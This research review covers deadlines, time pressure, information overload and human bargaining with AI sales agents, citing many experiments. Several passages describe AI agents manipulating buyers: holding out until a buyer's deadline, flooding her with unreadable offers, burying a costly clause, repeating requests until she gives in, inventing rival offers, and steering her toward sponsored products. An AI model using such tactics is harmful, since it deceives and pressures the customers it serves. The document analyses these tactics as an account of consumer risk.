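According to an early draft of the study *Commitment and Cheap Talk in Search Deterrence* (2019), a deadline the seller only claimed influenced buyers less than one the seller had to honour. Most sellers who could bluff said the offer would expire and then left it open.

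### Does hurry make people cautious?

Cautious players in the card game accepted more time-limited offers, so it matters whether time pressure itself makes people cautious. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 measured effects from 83 papers, with 65,574 respondents. In 61.5% of the effects, time pressure made people take less risk, and in the other 38.5% it made them take more. These percentages reflect only the direction of each effect, not its size.

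Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up their studies:

- **The comparison.** Studies that compare a time limit with no limit find more risk-taking than studies that compare a tight limit with a loose one. Vague limits produce less risk-taking than definite ones.
- **How people learn the odds.** People take fewer risks under pressure when they read a description of the odds than when they learn by trial and error.
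- **Gains and losses.** Pressure makes people more cautious when the outcome is described as a loss.
- **Real choices.** People are more cautious when they pick between options than when researchers measure their general attitude to risk.

*Tempus Fugit* (Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, 2013) finds that time pressure had no effect on choices between possible gains, but made people more averse to risk when they stood to lose money. Belli and colleagues find that pressure affects choices about losses differently in countries like India and countries like the United States, so culture seems to matter too.

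Sugden and colleagues found less caution under a tight time limit than under a looser one, although the meta-analysis would lead one to expect more. One exception doesn't refute a tendency found across many studies, but it is a reason not to use the meta-analysis to predict how well a particular sales tactic will work.

A bigger problem in applying any of this to selling is that buying isn't always the safe choice. It was safe in the card game because the player knew exactly what she would get. Consumer Researcher's *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, an article about the meta-analysis, gives the example of an early-bird cruise that someone might book without knowing whether she can get the time off work. Buying is the risky choice there, so a customer who becomes more cautious because of the deadline won't book. A used car with an unknown history is similar. The rival-buyer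 story may make not buying feel like the risky choice, because the customer starts thinking about losing the car instead of what might be wrong with it.

Time pressure can also simply make people's choices less consistent. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, found this effect rather than a change in people's taste for risk. Such random mistakes help a seller whose offer most unhurried buyers would reject, but hurt one whose offer most would accept. Suppose that a deadline makes three buyers in ten choose as if by tossing a coin. An offer that 10% of unhurried buyers would accept then sells to 22%, while one that 90% would accept sells to 78%.

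### Clocks, ticked boxes and customers short of money

Sugden and colleagues put a countdown clock next to every time-limited offer, at both speeds, so their results don't show how much the clock adds to the effect of the deadline. A cleaner test would show half the buyers a clock and tell the other half about the same deadline in words.

*When sales promotions make consumers experiencing financial restrictions purchase more or less* (Ulqinaku and Sarial-Abi, 2025) reports four experiments on people who felt short of money, which can include people on middle incomes. They were less likely to use a promotion if it was available only for a limited time. The researchers suggest that these people feel torn between wanting the bargain and thinking about what else the money could buy. The same people responded well to buy-one-get-one-free offers, which gave them something extra rather than only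 a lower price.

This is a little reassuring, because one might expect a deadline to work best on people who are worried about money. But people could ignore these promotions. Someone whose car has broken down and who has to get to work on Monday can't ignore every offer, and the study provides little evidence about how a deadline would affect her.

Time pressure may affect the details of a purchase more than the decision to buy. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) found that short decision times strengthened the effect of defaults that commit people to some action. A default is the option people get if they don't choose another. White gives the example of paying the suggested taxi tip because there is a flight to catch. The effect of defaults in general varies widely, from 0.1 to 0.8 standard deviations among the earlier studies that found one.

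This suggests that a seller could use the five-minute timer to sell extras rather than the car itself. A buyer who has already decided on the car may not need hurrying, but with two minutes left she is less likely to untick the service plan.

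## What do deadlines do in negotiations between people?

Unlike a shopper who can only accept or refuse a fixed price, people in a negotiation exchange offers, often about more than the price. A deadline usually binds both sides, because a dealer who runs out of time loses a sale. It can make them more willing to compromise, but it can also end the talks before they find a deal that suits them. Almost all the evidence comes from people bargaining with other people, so any conclusions about AI agents are inferences.

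### More deals or fewer?

*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) combined the results of earlier studies and found that negotiators under high time pressure conceded more, cooperated more and were more likely to reach agreement. The pressure changed their behaviour most when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple. It had less effect when the opponent was inflexible, so a seller may gain less from setting a deadline if they seem unwilling to compromise. The effect on cooperation was also weaker when negotiators could earn something by doing well, as people haggling over a car can.

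In *Bargaining under Time Pressure*, Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2015) found that a tight deadline kept many pairs from reaching a deal. They had 360 students at a Turkish university play department heads who had to divide a salary budget by text chat. The students first took a general knowledge quiz, and each pair learned which of them had done better and that the company used to give the better performer two-thirds of the money. If a pair didn't agree in time, both got nothing from the bargaining.

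| Time to agree | Pairs | Pairs that failed to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 89 | 4 (4.5%) |
| 90 seconds | 70 | 22 (31.4%) |
| 45 seconds | 21 | 8 (38.1%) |

Pairs with a ninety-second limit still had time to bargain, exchanging about five proposals on average, compared with between eleven and twelve for pairs with ten minutes. Agreement was difficult because both players had a respectable argument. The better performer could cite the old two-thirds rule, and the other could say that an equal split was fair. On average, better performers opened by asking for 69% of the money, while their partners offered them 50%. The shorter limit didn't make either side open more modestly or concede more, although the researchers could measure concessions only in pairs that reached a deal, which leaves out the most stubborn ones.

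Suppose two people have 27,000 points to divide. The better performer asks for 18,000 and the other offers 13,500, so they start 4,500 apart. If each gives up 500 points every thirty seconds, they agree after 135 seconds, and the better performer gets 15,750 points, or 58%. (The real average with ten minutes was 59%.) At the same pace under a 90-second limit, they are still 1,500 points apart when the money disappears.

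Pairs that agreed within 90 seconds divided the money much as the others had, with 60% going to the better performer. So the deadline barely shifted money from one side to the other, and mostly hurt both sides by causing talks to fail. Counting the failed talks, both better and worse performers earned roughly 30% less on average than they would have with ten minutes.

Exact fifty-fifty splits became rarer under time pressure, which may mean that hurried people rely on whatever precedent is available. In a sale, that precedent is often the seller's asking price.

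These results don't necessarily contradict the meta-analysis. The students had to reconcile two rival ideas of fairness, and the deadline seems to have harmed pairs most when their first offers were far apart, though the evidence for that is weak. Esade's *Tik tok tactics*, a business professor's summary of the research, argues that time pressure amplifies what people already want, so those keen on a deal make concessions while uncooperative people refuse to.

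Inexperience may also matter, since each student bargained only once. Karagözoğlu and Kocher describe a related experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Players with little time rejected about 60% of offers, while those with plenty rejected 20%, but the difference disappeared when people played repeatedly.

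### Waiting until the last minute

Half of the deals made under the 90-second limit came in the last five seconds, and even with a ten-minute limit, 31% did. *Bargaining under a Deadline* (Gneezy and colleagues, 2003) cites a similar pattern in a set of civil court cases, in which 70% of settlements came in the last 30 days before trial. It also cites experiments by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), who found that agreements clustered just before the deadline under a range of conditions.

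People may have good reasons to wait. A bargainer can show that they are in a strong position by not hurrying. Early offers can also backfire, because someone who turns down $500 may be too embarrassed to accept $450 later. A failed early offer then makes the eventual deal more expensive, so both sides hold back.

A negotiator can also wait until just before the deadline to make an offer. This leaves the other side time only to accept or refuse, which turns the negotiation back into a take-it-or-leave-it sale. Galbraith (2015), in *Deadlines as Behavior in Diplomacy and International Law*, reports that people in Gneezy and colleagues' experiments did this, but less than a perfectly rational player would. An AI agent could do it more consistently if it can keep track of time.

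### The trades that hurried people miss

When two sides have several issues to settle, they can reach a deal before the deadline and still both do badly. Suppose the car buyer and the dealer have agreed on a price but not on the delivery date or the warranty. The dealer can deliver the car today or up to four weeks from now. Each week of earlier delivery saves the buyer $200 in car hire and costs the dealer $50 in overtime. The dealer can also add up to four years of warranty. Each year costs the dealer $250 but is worth only $100 to the buyer, who drives very little.

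With two minutes left, they split everything down the middle.

| Deal | Worth to the buyer | Cost to the dealer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car in two weeks, two years of warranty | $600 | $600 |
| Car today, no extra warranty | $800 | $200 |

The second deal leaves the buyer $200 and the dealer $400 better off than the even split, though the even split looks fair. The two miss the better deal if each assumes that the other has the same priorities, so that one's gain must be the other's loss. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School calls this assumption the "mythical fixed pie", according to the Program on Negotiation's *business negotiation strategies*. Asking "which of these matters more to you?" might be enough to correct it, but somebody has to think to ask and listen to the answer.

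Hurried people seem to negotiate worse. De Dreu (2003), in *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation*, reports two studies. In the first, negotiators under high time pressure relied more on stereotypes about their opponent. In the second, they were less likely to give up the mistaken "fixed pie" belief that one side can gain only what the other loses, and they reached fewer deals that benefited both sides.

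Galbraith explains that both groups in the second study had the same amount of time. De Dreu told one group that it was more than enough and the other that it would be tight. The group that was told time would be tight found fewer good trades, so feeling rushed was enough to do harm even when people had no less time to look.

In the card game described earlier, hurried shoppers chose about as sensibly as everyone else. But they only had to judge a price, while De Dreu's negotiators also had to work out what somebody else wanted. This gives an AI agent's principal a reason not to hurry people, because the dealer in the example loses more from the rushed split than the buyer does.

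The reason is weaker if the agent can work out the better trade by itself. It could then offer the car today with no extra warranty, add $190 to the price, and leave the buyer only $10 better off than under the even split. The dealer would gain $590.

### When only one side has a deadline

Negotiators with a deadline usually keep it secret. Don Moore, a psychologist who studies negotiation, has found that this is often a mistake. The Program on Negotiation's *Famous Negotiations Cases* reports that even experienced negotiators expected a shared deadline to hurt them and help the other side. They forgot that the other side would also be under pressure.

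A buyer who keeps a deadline secret can end up paying more. Suppose a seller starts at $30,000, is willing to go down to $29,000, and plans to cut the price by $200 every half hour. If the buyer has to leave in an hour and doesn't say so, the price will fall only to $29,600. A seller who knows about the deadline and wants the sale has no reason to save the remaining cuts for after the buyer has left.

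*Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* describes an experiment that varied time pressure, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's outside option was. Negotiators did better when they revealed their final deadlines, even if their outside options were poor.

The evidence from Gino and Moore (2008), *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines*, calls for some caution. Moore stated in 2024 that his co-author, Francesca Gino, had run the study and collected and analysed its data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in other papers. She denies the misconduct. The case for revealing deadlines doesn't rest on this study alone, because Moore had already argued for it in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (2004).

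The advice also applies only to final deadlines, after which there can be no deal. Esade's professor gives the example of selling his flat in Barcelona to a keen buyer whose cheap mortgage offer ran out at the end of the following week. If they had missed that date, the buyer would probably have had to look for somewhere cheaper, and the professor would have lost the sale.

A time cost makes talks more expensive the longer they last but, unlike a deadline, never ends them, and it can be much higher for one side. For example, a start-up burning through its investors' money loses more from each week of delay than the established software company it is bargaining with. The side with the lower time cost can threaten to prolong the talks, much as in Rubinstein's model. Esade therefore advises negotiators to reveal a deadline but hide a high time cost.

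A person haggling with an AI agent will almost always lose more from a long negotiation than the other side does, and she can't hide this, because any firm knows that its customers have other things to do. Esade suggests that the side that loses more from delay may gain by imposing its own deadline. The Program on Negotiation similarly recommends telling a car salesperson at the start that you have only an hour, because some salespeople drag out the haggling so that customers feel too invested to leave.

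A deadline that binds both sides can hurt one more than the other. During the American basketball lockout of 1998–99, the team owners announced that they would cancel the rest of the season if there was no agreement by January 7. The date was largely arbitrary, but the owners had publicly committed to it. The players settled a day early, on terms that strongly favoured the owners.

### Slow answers

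Kellogg Insight's *In Price Negotiations, Every Second Counts* (2026) describes a study by Jessica Fong and Caio Waisman of delays between offers in millions of eBay negotiations. The longer one side took to answer, the less likely the other was to keep negotiating. The sale was more likely to fall through when the seller was slow, but the seller was more likely to accept the buyer's offer when the buyer was slow. Fong reports in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* that even short delays had these effects.

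An AI agent that answers in four seconds has an advantage over a slow human seller even if it never mentions a deadline, because the buyer has less time to lose interest. The buyer's own delays may be less useful against an agent. A human seller may take her silence as a sign that she is losing interest, but an agent will respond to silence only if its design or instructions lead it to.

But making a buyer wait can also help the seller. Duke Fuqua's *When Waiting Pays* describes three studies of people bargaining over mugs, tumblers and USB drives. An unexpected delay made them more likely to buy, and a 90-second delay sometimes also raised the price. Desai, one of the researchers, suggests that customers who have put in time and effort think differently about the purchase. On eBay, a waiting buyer can look at other listings, which may explain why slow sellers do badly there.

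### When the other side is an AI agent

De Dreu's findings are the most likely to apply to negotiations with AI agents, because they concern how people think under time pressure, and that may not depend much on whether a person or an agent creates the pressure. An agent's instant replies might even make a buyer feel rushed when she has plenty of time, although his studies didn't test this.

Moore's advice to reveal a deadline is riskier to follow. Revealing a deadline helps because the other side worries about losing the deal and concedes sooner. In Sandholm and Vulkan's model of automated negotiators, neither side concedes early. Making an offer suggests that one's time is running out, so both sides wait until the one with the earlier deadline concedes everything. People seldom bargain like this, but a firm could program its agent to. If a buyer says she has to leave at two, the agent can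 hold its price until 1:59 and then make a single offer.

A buyer who has to leave a chat at two is safer if the dealer would really lose the sale when she goes, perhaps because she is due at another showroom at half past. If she can reopen the chat after work, two o'clock is not a final deadline, and telling the dealer's agent about it gives the agent no reason to concede.

People bargaining for themselves may be easier to hurry than representatives. Galbraith cites experiments by Mosterd and Rutte in which negotiators under time pressure conceded more readily when bargaining for themselves, but less readily when representing others. This suggests that a shopper is more vulnerable to an AI agent's deadline than a company's purchasing manager is. An AI agent always bargains for someone else, but it may not share the human reluctance to give away another person's money.

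Time pressure can also make human sellers less honest. In an experiment by Kern and Chugh that Galbraith describes, people imagined selling a stereo and said how likely they were to tell the buyer about a rival offer that didn't exist. Some read that they had a 25% chance of gaining the sale, and others read the equivalent, that they had a 75% chance of losing it. When they had to answer quickly, the people who read about losing were significantly more willing to invent the rival offer. When they could take their time, the wording made almost no difference. An AI agent such as the one on Xianyu can make the same kind of false claim without being under time pressure.

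## Do floods of offers and information impair choice?

An AI agent can leave a buyer short of time without setting a deadline, by sending her more than she can read. The harm to her is less certain than it may seem, because long lists of options often do people no harm and the best evidence on AI and large amounts of information comes from politics rather than sales.

The reading load of an offer is the number of words sent, divided by the number a person can read in the time allowed. For W words, a reading speed of r words a minute and T minutes,

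reading load = W / (r × T)

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that the average adult silently reads English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Suppose the car dealer's agent sends an 1,800-word offer that lapses in five minutes. At about 240 words a minute, the buyer can read only 1,200 words before it lapses, so the load is 1,800/1,200, or 1.5, and she can't finish the offer even once. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the load would range from about 2.1 for the slowest of them to 1.2 for the fastest.

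Now suppose the agent sends a revised package of the same length every minute. In five minutes she receives 9,000 words, a load of 7.5. She gets about 240 words into each version before the next one replaces it. If she starts from the top each time, she may read nearly the same opening five times.

A load below 1 doesn't mean that she has enough time, because comparing two loan offers takes longer than reading one. We can use the measure to identify offers that are impossible to read in the time available, but not to tell whether anyone has understood an offer.

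An agent can also be long-winded without anyone intending it. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) tested how the small model GPT-5-nano replied to a few invented buyers. The replies averaged 253 words, or 268 when the model was told to act as a seller. Two replies to an urgent enquiry about an office were 427 and 473 words long, and the longer one would take two minutes to read. One buyer asked not to get another list of pros and cons, but still got at least 200 words. The study didn't measure how the length affected buyers.

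### Too many options

Most research on choosing among many options involves no AI agent and often no seller, only a display that researchers set up. In the best-known experiment, Iyengar and Lepper invited shoppers to taste jams from a selection of either 6 or 24. Of those who saw 6 jams, 30% bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

A later attempt to repeat this in a German supermarket found no such effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 people in total. On average, the experiments compared about 7 options with about 34. The mean effect of the larger set was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations. Published articles were also more likely than unpublished ones to report harm from larger sets.

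However, the experiments behind this average differ widely in their results. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 results covering 7,202 people in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*. They found that more options do more harm when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to get the choice over with. Once they allowed for these conditions, the overall effect was significant. The effect also depends on what researchers measure, as McShane and Böckenholt (2017) show with a more detailed statistical model in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*.

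Sometimes more choice is better. In *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025), more than 2,248 people gave real money to British charities, and a longer list of charities led to better donation outcomes and a better experience for the donors. A person who already knows which charity she likes can ignore the rest of the list, but someone comparing car loans she doesn't fully understand has a harder job, and is closer to the conditions in which Chernev and colleagues expect more options to impair choice.

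The effect of adding options also depends on how much detail comes with each one. In one experiment that Scheibehenne and colleagues review, people chose from either 6 or 30 pencils. The larger set reduced their satisfaction by 0.81 standard deviations when the descriptions covered six features, but not when they covered only one. A car deal has a price, an interest rate, a loan length, a warranty and a service plan, so choosing among thirty versions of it is more like choosing among the pencils described by six features.

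Time pressure may also matter. In an early experiment with chocolates, also in that review, a large selection reduced satisfaction by 1.21 standard deviations among rushed people and by 0.08 among the others. Each comparison had only 21 people, so the true difference could be much smaller. Inbar, Botti and Hanko (2011), in *Decision speed and choice regret*, suggest that people assume a quick choice is a bad one, and that a large selection makes them feel they rushed. That would explain their regret even if they chose no worse.

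A long list may also take a buyer more time than she notices. Fasolo, Carmeci and Misuraca (2009), in *The effect of choice complexity on perception of time spent choosing*, found that people choosing one of 24 mobile phones tended to underestimate how long they had spent. A buyer with a five-minute limit could therefore have less time left than she thinks.

Flooding a buyer with offers or information may not help the seller. Most of the shoppers who saw 24 jams bought none, and a buyer who faces thirty car packages may also leave without buying. A seller has more to gain from hiding one bad term in a deal that otherwise looks attractive.

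### How volume hides the term that matters

Suppose one clause in the 1,800-word offer adds $1,450 to the cost. If the clause could be anywhere and the buyer has time to read two-thirds of the text, she has about a two-in-three chance of seeing it. If a new version arrives every minute, she reads only 240 words of the last one, and her chance falls to 13%. If the seller puts the clause in the final paragraph, a buyer who reads from the top will miss it in either case.

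Real buyers skim for whatever seems important, which helps only if they know what to look for. Dhar and Nowlis, in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, argue from five studies that hurried people rely more on "noncompensatory" rules, under which a strength on one feature can't make up for a weakness on another. For example, the car buyer whose rule is "nothing over $520 a month" rejects the five-year loan at $593 a month and keeps the six-year loan at $514, which costs more in total.

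The agent can benefit from this even if it states the total cost accurately, by putting that figure in the middle of a long message and the monthly payment at the top.

### Persuading people with more claims

Researchers have tested AI systems that give people a lot of information, though mostly on political questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain chat with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The models moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale when told to emphasize facts and evidence, and by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible.

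Each additional checkable claim was associated with a shift of 0.30 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across the experiment's conditions.

Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62% when the model was told to use information. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling another model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

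A more direct test limited an AI to human speed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes, and some later returned after about eight hours of coaching. The researchers also tested an AI restricted to writing about as much as a debater and taking about as long to reply.

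| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before reply | Opinion shift compared with the unrestricted AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points less |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points less |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points less |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The researchers limited length and speed together, so the experiment can't show how much each limit contributed.

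These people probably had enough time to read all the text they received. A 294-word reply takes about 75 seconds to read, and the typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes, so reading would have taken about half the time (a reading load of about 0.5).

A person who gets 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds to check each one, even if she does nothing else. People also couldn't tell when an AI or a debater was wrong. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. A car buyer would probably have similar trouble if an agent sent her a dozen facts about resale values and repair costs.

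### From opinions to purchases

Political persuasion differs from selling because a person who changes her mind about a tax pays nothing and can change it back the next day. Methods that change people's opinions may also fail to get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 people. In the second experiment, a conversation with the AI raised the signing rate by an average of 19.7 percentage points.

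Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change what they thought of a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign it. It still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which combined all the others. Information may therefore help close a sale without being the main reason people buy.

In a follow-up to the debating experiments, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised about 15p more per person than the fundraisers. It had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, but the researchers didn't test a restricted version here, so the result doesn't show whether the volume of information caused the gain.

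The test closest to shopping is in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In it, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Of the people who used a search engine that put those books first, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used an AI model instructed to promote them.

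The AI wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. It also described the other books flatly and added warnings about them. These two patterns predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored books did. The researchers didn't vary them separately, however, so the link may not be causal. An agent can evidently steer people by writing more about one option than the others, without overloading them with text.

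The books cost an average of $7.40, and people didn't pay for them or face a deadline. The study shows that an AI agent can redirect a choice between similar products, but it doesn't test whether a long message can get someone to accept an expensive loan.

### Asking again

A buyer has to refuse every request, while the agent needs her to accept only once. Suppose she has a 5% chance of agreeing each time the agent asks her to add a service plan. After 20 requests, the chance that she has agreed is

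1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This assumes that her earlier refusals don't affect her next answer, which is probably too favourable to the agent. Someone who has said no five times usually means it, and may be getting annoyed. If each refusal halves the chance that she agrees next time, the overall chance that she ever agrees never gets much above 10%, however often the agent asks.

There is little direct evidence on which of these is closer to the truth. The closest comes from the petition study, where one of the strategies was "commitment escalation", which uses a small agreement to prepare the way for a larger one. It raised signing by 20.6 points, about the same as most of the other strategies. But this strategy builds on something a person has already agreed to, while a seller who keeps asking is trying to reverse a refusal.

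Refusing also takes effort. Just reading the 20 requests would take the buyer about 25 minutes if each were as long as the AI's messages in the debating experiments. The agent could send them at almost no cost, and a tired buyer may accept the service plan to end the conversation.

Persuasion fades, which gives a seller a reason to ask for a signature immediately or to contact the buyer again soon. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the political debates again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A buyer who signed while the effect was strong may still have the loan after it fades, whereas a voter whose opinion drifts back has lost little. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

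### When more information helps

An AI agent can also save a buyer time. It could tell her, "This car costs $600 less today but about $1,450 more in total, because its loan runs a year longer at a higher rate." She can read that in six seconds, and it is more useful than another 1,800 words. She could then ask what happens if she repays early and get an answer without searching the contract.

Some evidence suggests that chatting with an AI is harmless when nobody tells it to sell. In the book experiment, one version of the AI put sponsored books first but described them neutrally. With that version, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, which wasn't significantly more than with the search engine. People who used that version were also more satisfied than those who used the search engine.

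But so were the people the AI had steered. A dealer therefore can't use good reviews to show that its agent helps buyers.

Length isn't a reliable test either. "Lower price and lower monthly payment" is a short and accurate summary of the six-year loan, but it leaves out what the buyer most needs to know. A long list can be easy to use if it is well organised. Scheibehenne and colleagues describe an experiment in which more options reduced satisfaction only when the options weren't sorted into categories.

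A message is better judged by whether it leaves the buyer with less to examine before she can compare the deal with her outside option. A revised offer with the changes marked does this, as long as the earlier version stays open while she reads. A complete new package every minute gives her more to examine, even if each one is slightly cheaper than the last. A detailed answer to a question she asked also differs from the same text sent unprompted, because she has decided that it is worth her time.

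A firm could test its agent by copying the debating experiment. It would give half its customers the usual agent and half a version limited to short, slower messages, then ask everyone what the deal costs in total. If customers with the usual agent buy more often but are less likely to know the cost, the extra text is probably overwhelming them. If they know the cost better, the agent is probably helping them, even if they buy less.

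## What happens when people bargain with AI agents?

Only a few experiments have had people negotiate with AI agents. They show that people treat an AI differently from how they treat another person, and that who makes the first offer matters a great deal. None compares short deadlines with long ones, so they provide only indirect evidence about hurrying people.

### A hundred points and three chances to agree

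Fu and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment, at the University of Osaka in March 2026. Seventy-eight people, mostly students, each played ten rounds of a game in which two players bargained over how to split 100 points. Player 1 proposed a split, and player 2 could accept it or make a counteroffer. Player 1 could then accept the counteroffer or make a final offer. If player 2 refused the final offer, both got nothing.

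Each new stage shrank the players' points, multiplying player 1's by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4, as in a short version of Rubinstein's model. If both cared only about points, they could work backwards from the last stage, where player 1 could keep all 100. That is worth 60 to him one stage earlier, so player 2 would have to offer him 60 and keep 40. Those 40 points are worth only 16 to her at the start, so player 1 should open by offering her 16.

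Almost nobody offered so little. The researchers compared three groups of 26 people. People in the first group bargained with each other. The second group bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose points went to nobody. The third group also bargained with GPT-5.4, but the model's points could end up paying another participant. For both of these groups, the researchers gave the model only the rules and a request to earn as many points as possible.

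| | Person against person | Person against AI | Person against AI that could earn for someone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed in the first stage | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Average opening offer by a person | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People who accepted an opening offer below 50 | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Average points for people who opened | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average points for people who answered | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

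People reached agreement with the AI no earlier or later than with a person. But they offered the AI less, and they proposed an even split in only 9 of 130 rounds against the AI, compared with 27 of 130 against a person. The advantage of making the first offer grew from about 13 points against a person to about 20 against the AI.

Most of that growth came from people doing well against the AI, which usually accepted their smaller offers. The AI also bargained badly when it refused an offer. It proposed giving the person 58 points on average, which left it 42, worth about 17 after the delay. In 40 of its 41 refusals, it turned down more than it would have gotten from its own counteroffer. A firm would presumably fix this before using the agent with customers.

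### If the agent always opens

In the laboratory, people switched at random between making the first offer and answering one. A dealer's agent normally names a price first. Against GPT-5.4, someone who made the first offer half the time would average about 46.5 points, while someone who only answered its offers would average 36.7, about a fifth less.

But she would do about as badly against a person who always opened. People who answered a human opener averaged 38.0 points, and the researchers' tests give conflicting results on whether the 1.3-point difference is reliable. The disadvantage here comes from the role. Player 1 made the first offer, lost less by waiting and also made the last offer, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these three advantages. An AI agent selling cars could easily have all three.

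GPT-5.4 made only limited use of its advantage. It opened by offering exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds, and people nearly always accepted. An agent that a firm had tuned for profit might offer 30, or learn which customers would accept 25. Nobody has published an experiment with such an agent.

People also got used to the AI. Human proposers lowered their opening offers by about a point per round against every kind of opponent. By the later rounds, people were accepting nearly all of the AI's low offers, and in the last five rounds they were more likely to accept a low offer from the AI than from another person. This could matter for customers who deal with the same agent every month.

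### Less generous, but perhaps less resentful

The lower offers to the AI may have little to do with how it behaves. To test the effect of the label alone, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain over 12 points in groups of three. Any two players could agree on a split. Each player saw the others labeled "Human" or "AI", although all of them were human.

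In groups that included both players labeled as human and players labeled as AI, those labeled as AI earned about 18% less per round. Opening offers to them were about 0.7 points lower, and this gap was about the same when the instructions said the AI was acting for a person. Fu and colleagues similarly found that people did not offer the AI more when its points could pay someone else.

In the Osaka experiment, people accepted 98% of low offers when the AI's points could pay another participant. A dealer's agent also earns money for someone, but people probably sympathize more with a fellow student than with a dealership. In that group, people's own bargaining also determined their pay only half the time, which may have made them less inclined to fight over a bad offer.

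People who bargained with the AI reported less anger and disappointment than those who faced a person, and fewer said they had punished unfair offers. The job candidates described earlier often retaliated against employers who had given them exploding offers. If software provokes less resentment, a seller could use it to hurry customers while losing less goodwill. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) similarly find in *Bad News?* that people resist unfavourable treatment less when it comes from an AI, and give an AI less credit for treating them well.

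Other studies suggest the opposite. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Borthakur and others (2025) in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a person. They also cite *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022), in which many people gave up money to bargain with a human instead of an AI. A buyer who dislikes bots may leave the chat, and an experiment that pays people to stay would not measure that.

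### When the AI seems to know the price

Everyone in the Osaka game knew what the 100 points were worth, but a car buyer doesn't know what a used car is worth and may assume that the dealer's software can value it accurately.

*Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) reports five studies of people negotiating with shops, other businesses and other consumers. People adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm had made the offer, because they believed the algorithm was precise and well informed about the market. This presumably kept them closer to the algorithm's price. The effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds and weaker when people were given reason to doubt the AI's accuracy.

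These results don't necessarily conflict with the lower offers in Osaka. People may feel free to offer an AI less when they know what is at stake, but defer to it when they don't. Not knowing seems much more common in a sale. An agent that asks $30,000 for a car could then gain something just by seeming like a calculator, and the buyer would need time to check a few similar cars to correct for this. But Shen and Jin used imagined negotiations, and people may argue harder when the money is their own.

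The form of the bargaining also affects how well an AI does. In *Haggling with a Bot*, Chen and Huang (2026) had people play retailers who negotiated a wholesale price and quantity with an AI supplier. According to Fu and colleagues, most results resembled those of negotiations between two people. The AI got higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the gains in one situation, where the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

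Suppose a shop orders 100 coats at $60 each and sells 70 of them at $100, making $1,000. If the supplier charges $65 instead, the profit falls to $500. Each offer is harder to evaluate because the shopkeeper also has to guess how many coats she will sell. If she can only reply with numbers, she can't explain the risk of unsold coats or suggest returning them.

That explanation is a guess, but it suggests a problem with limiting sales agents to bare offers. The limit would stop an agent from flooding the buyer with information, but it might also take away the buyer's best way of pushing back. A firm could instead shorten its agent's messages and still let the buyer write as much as she likes.

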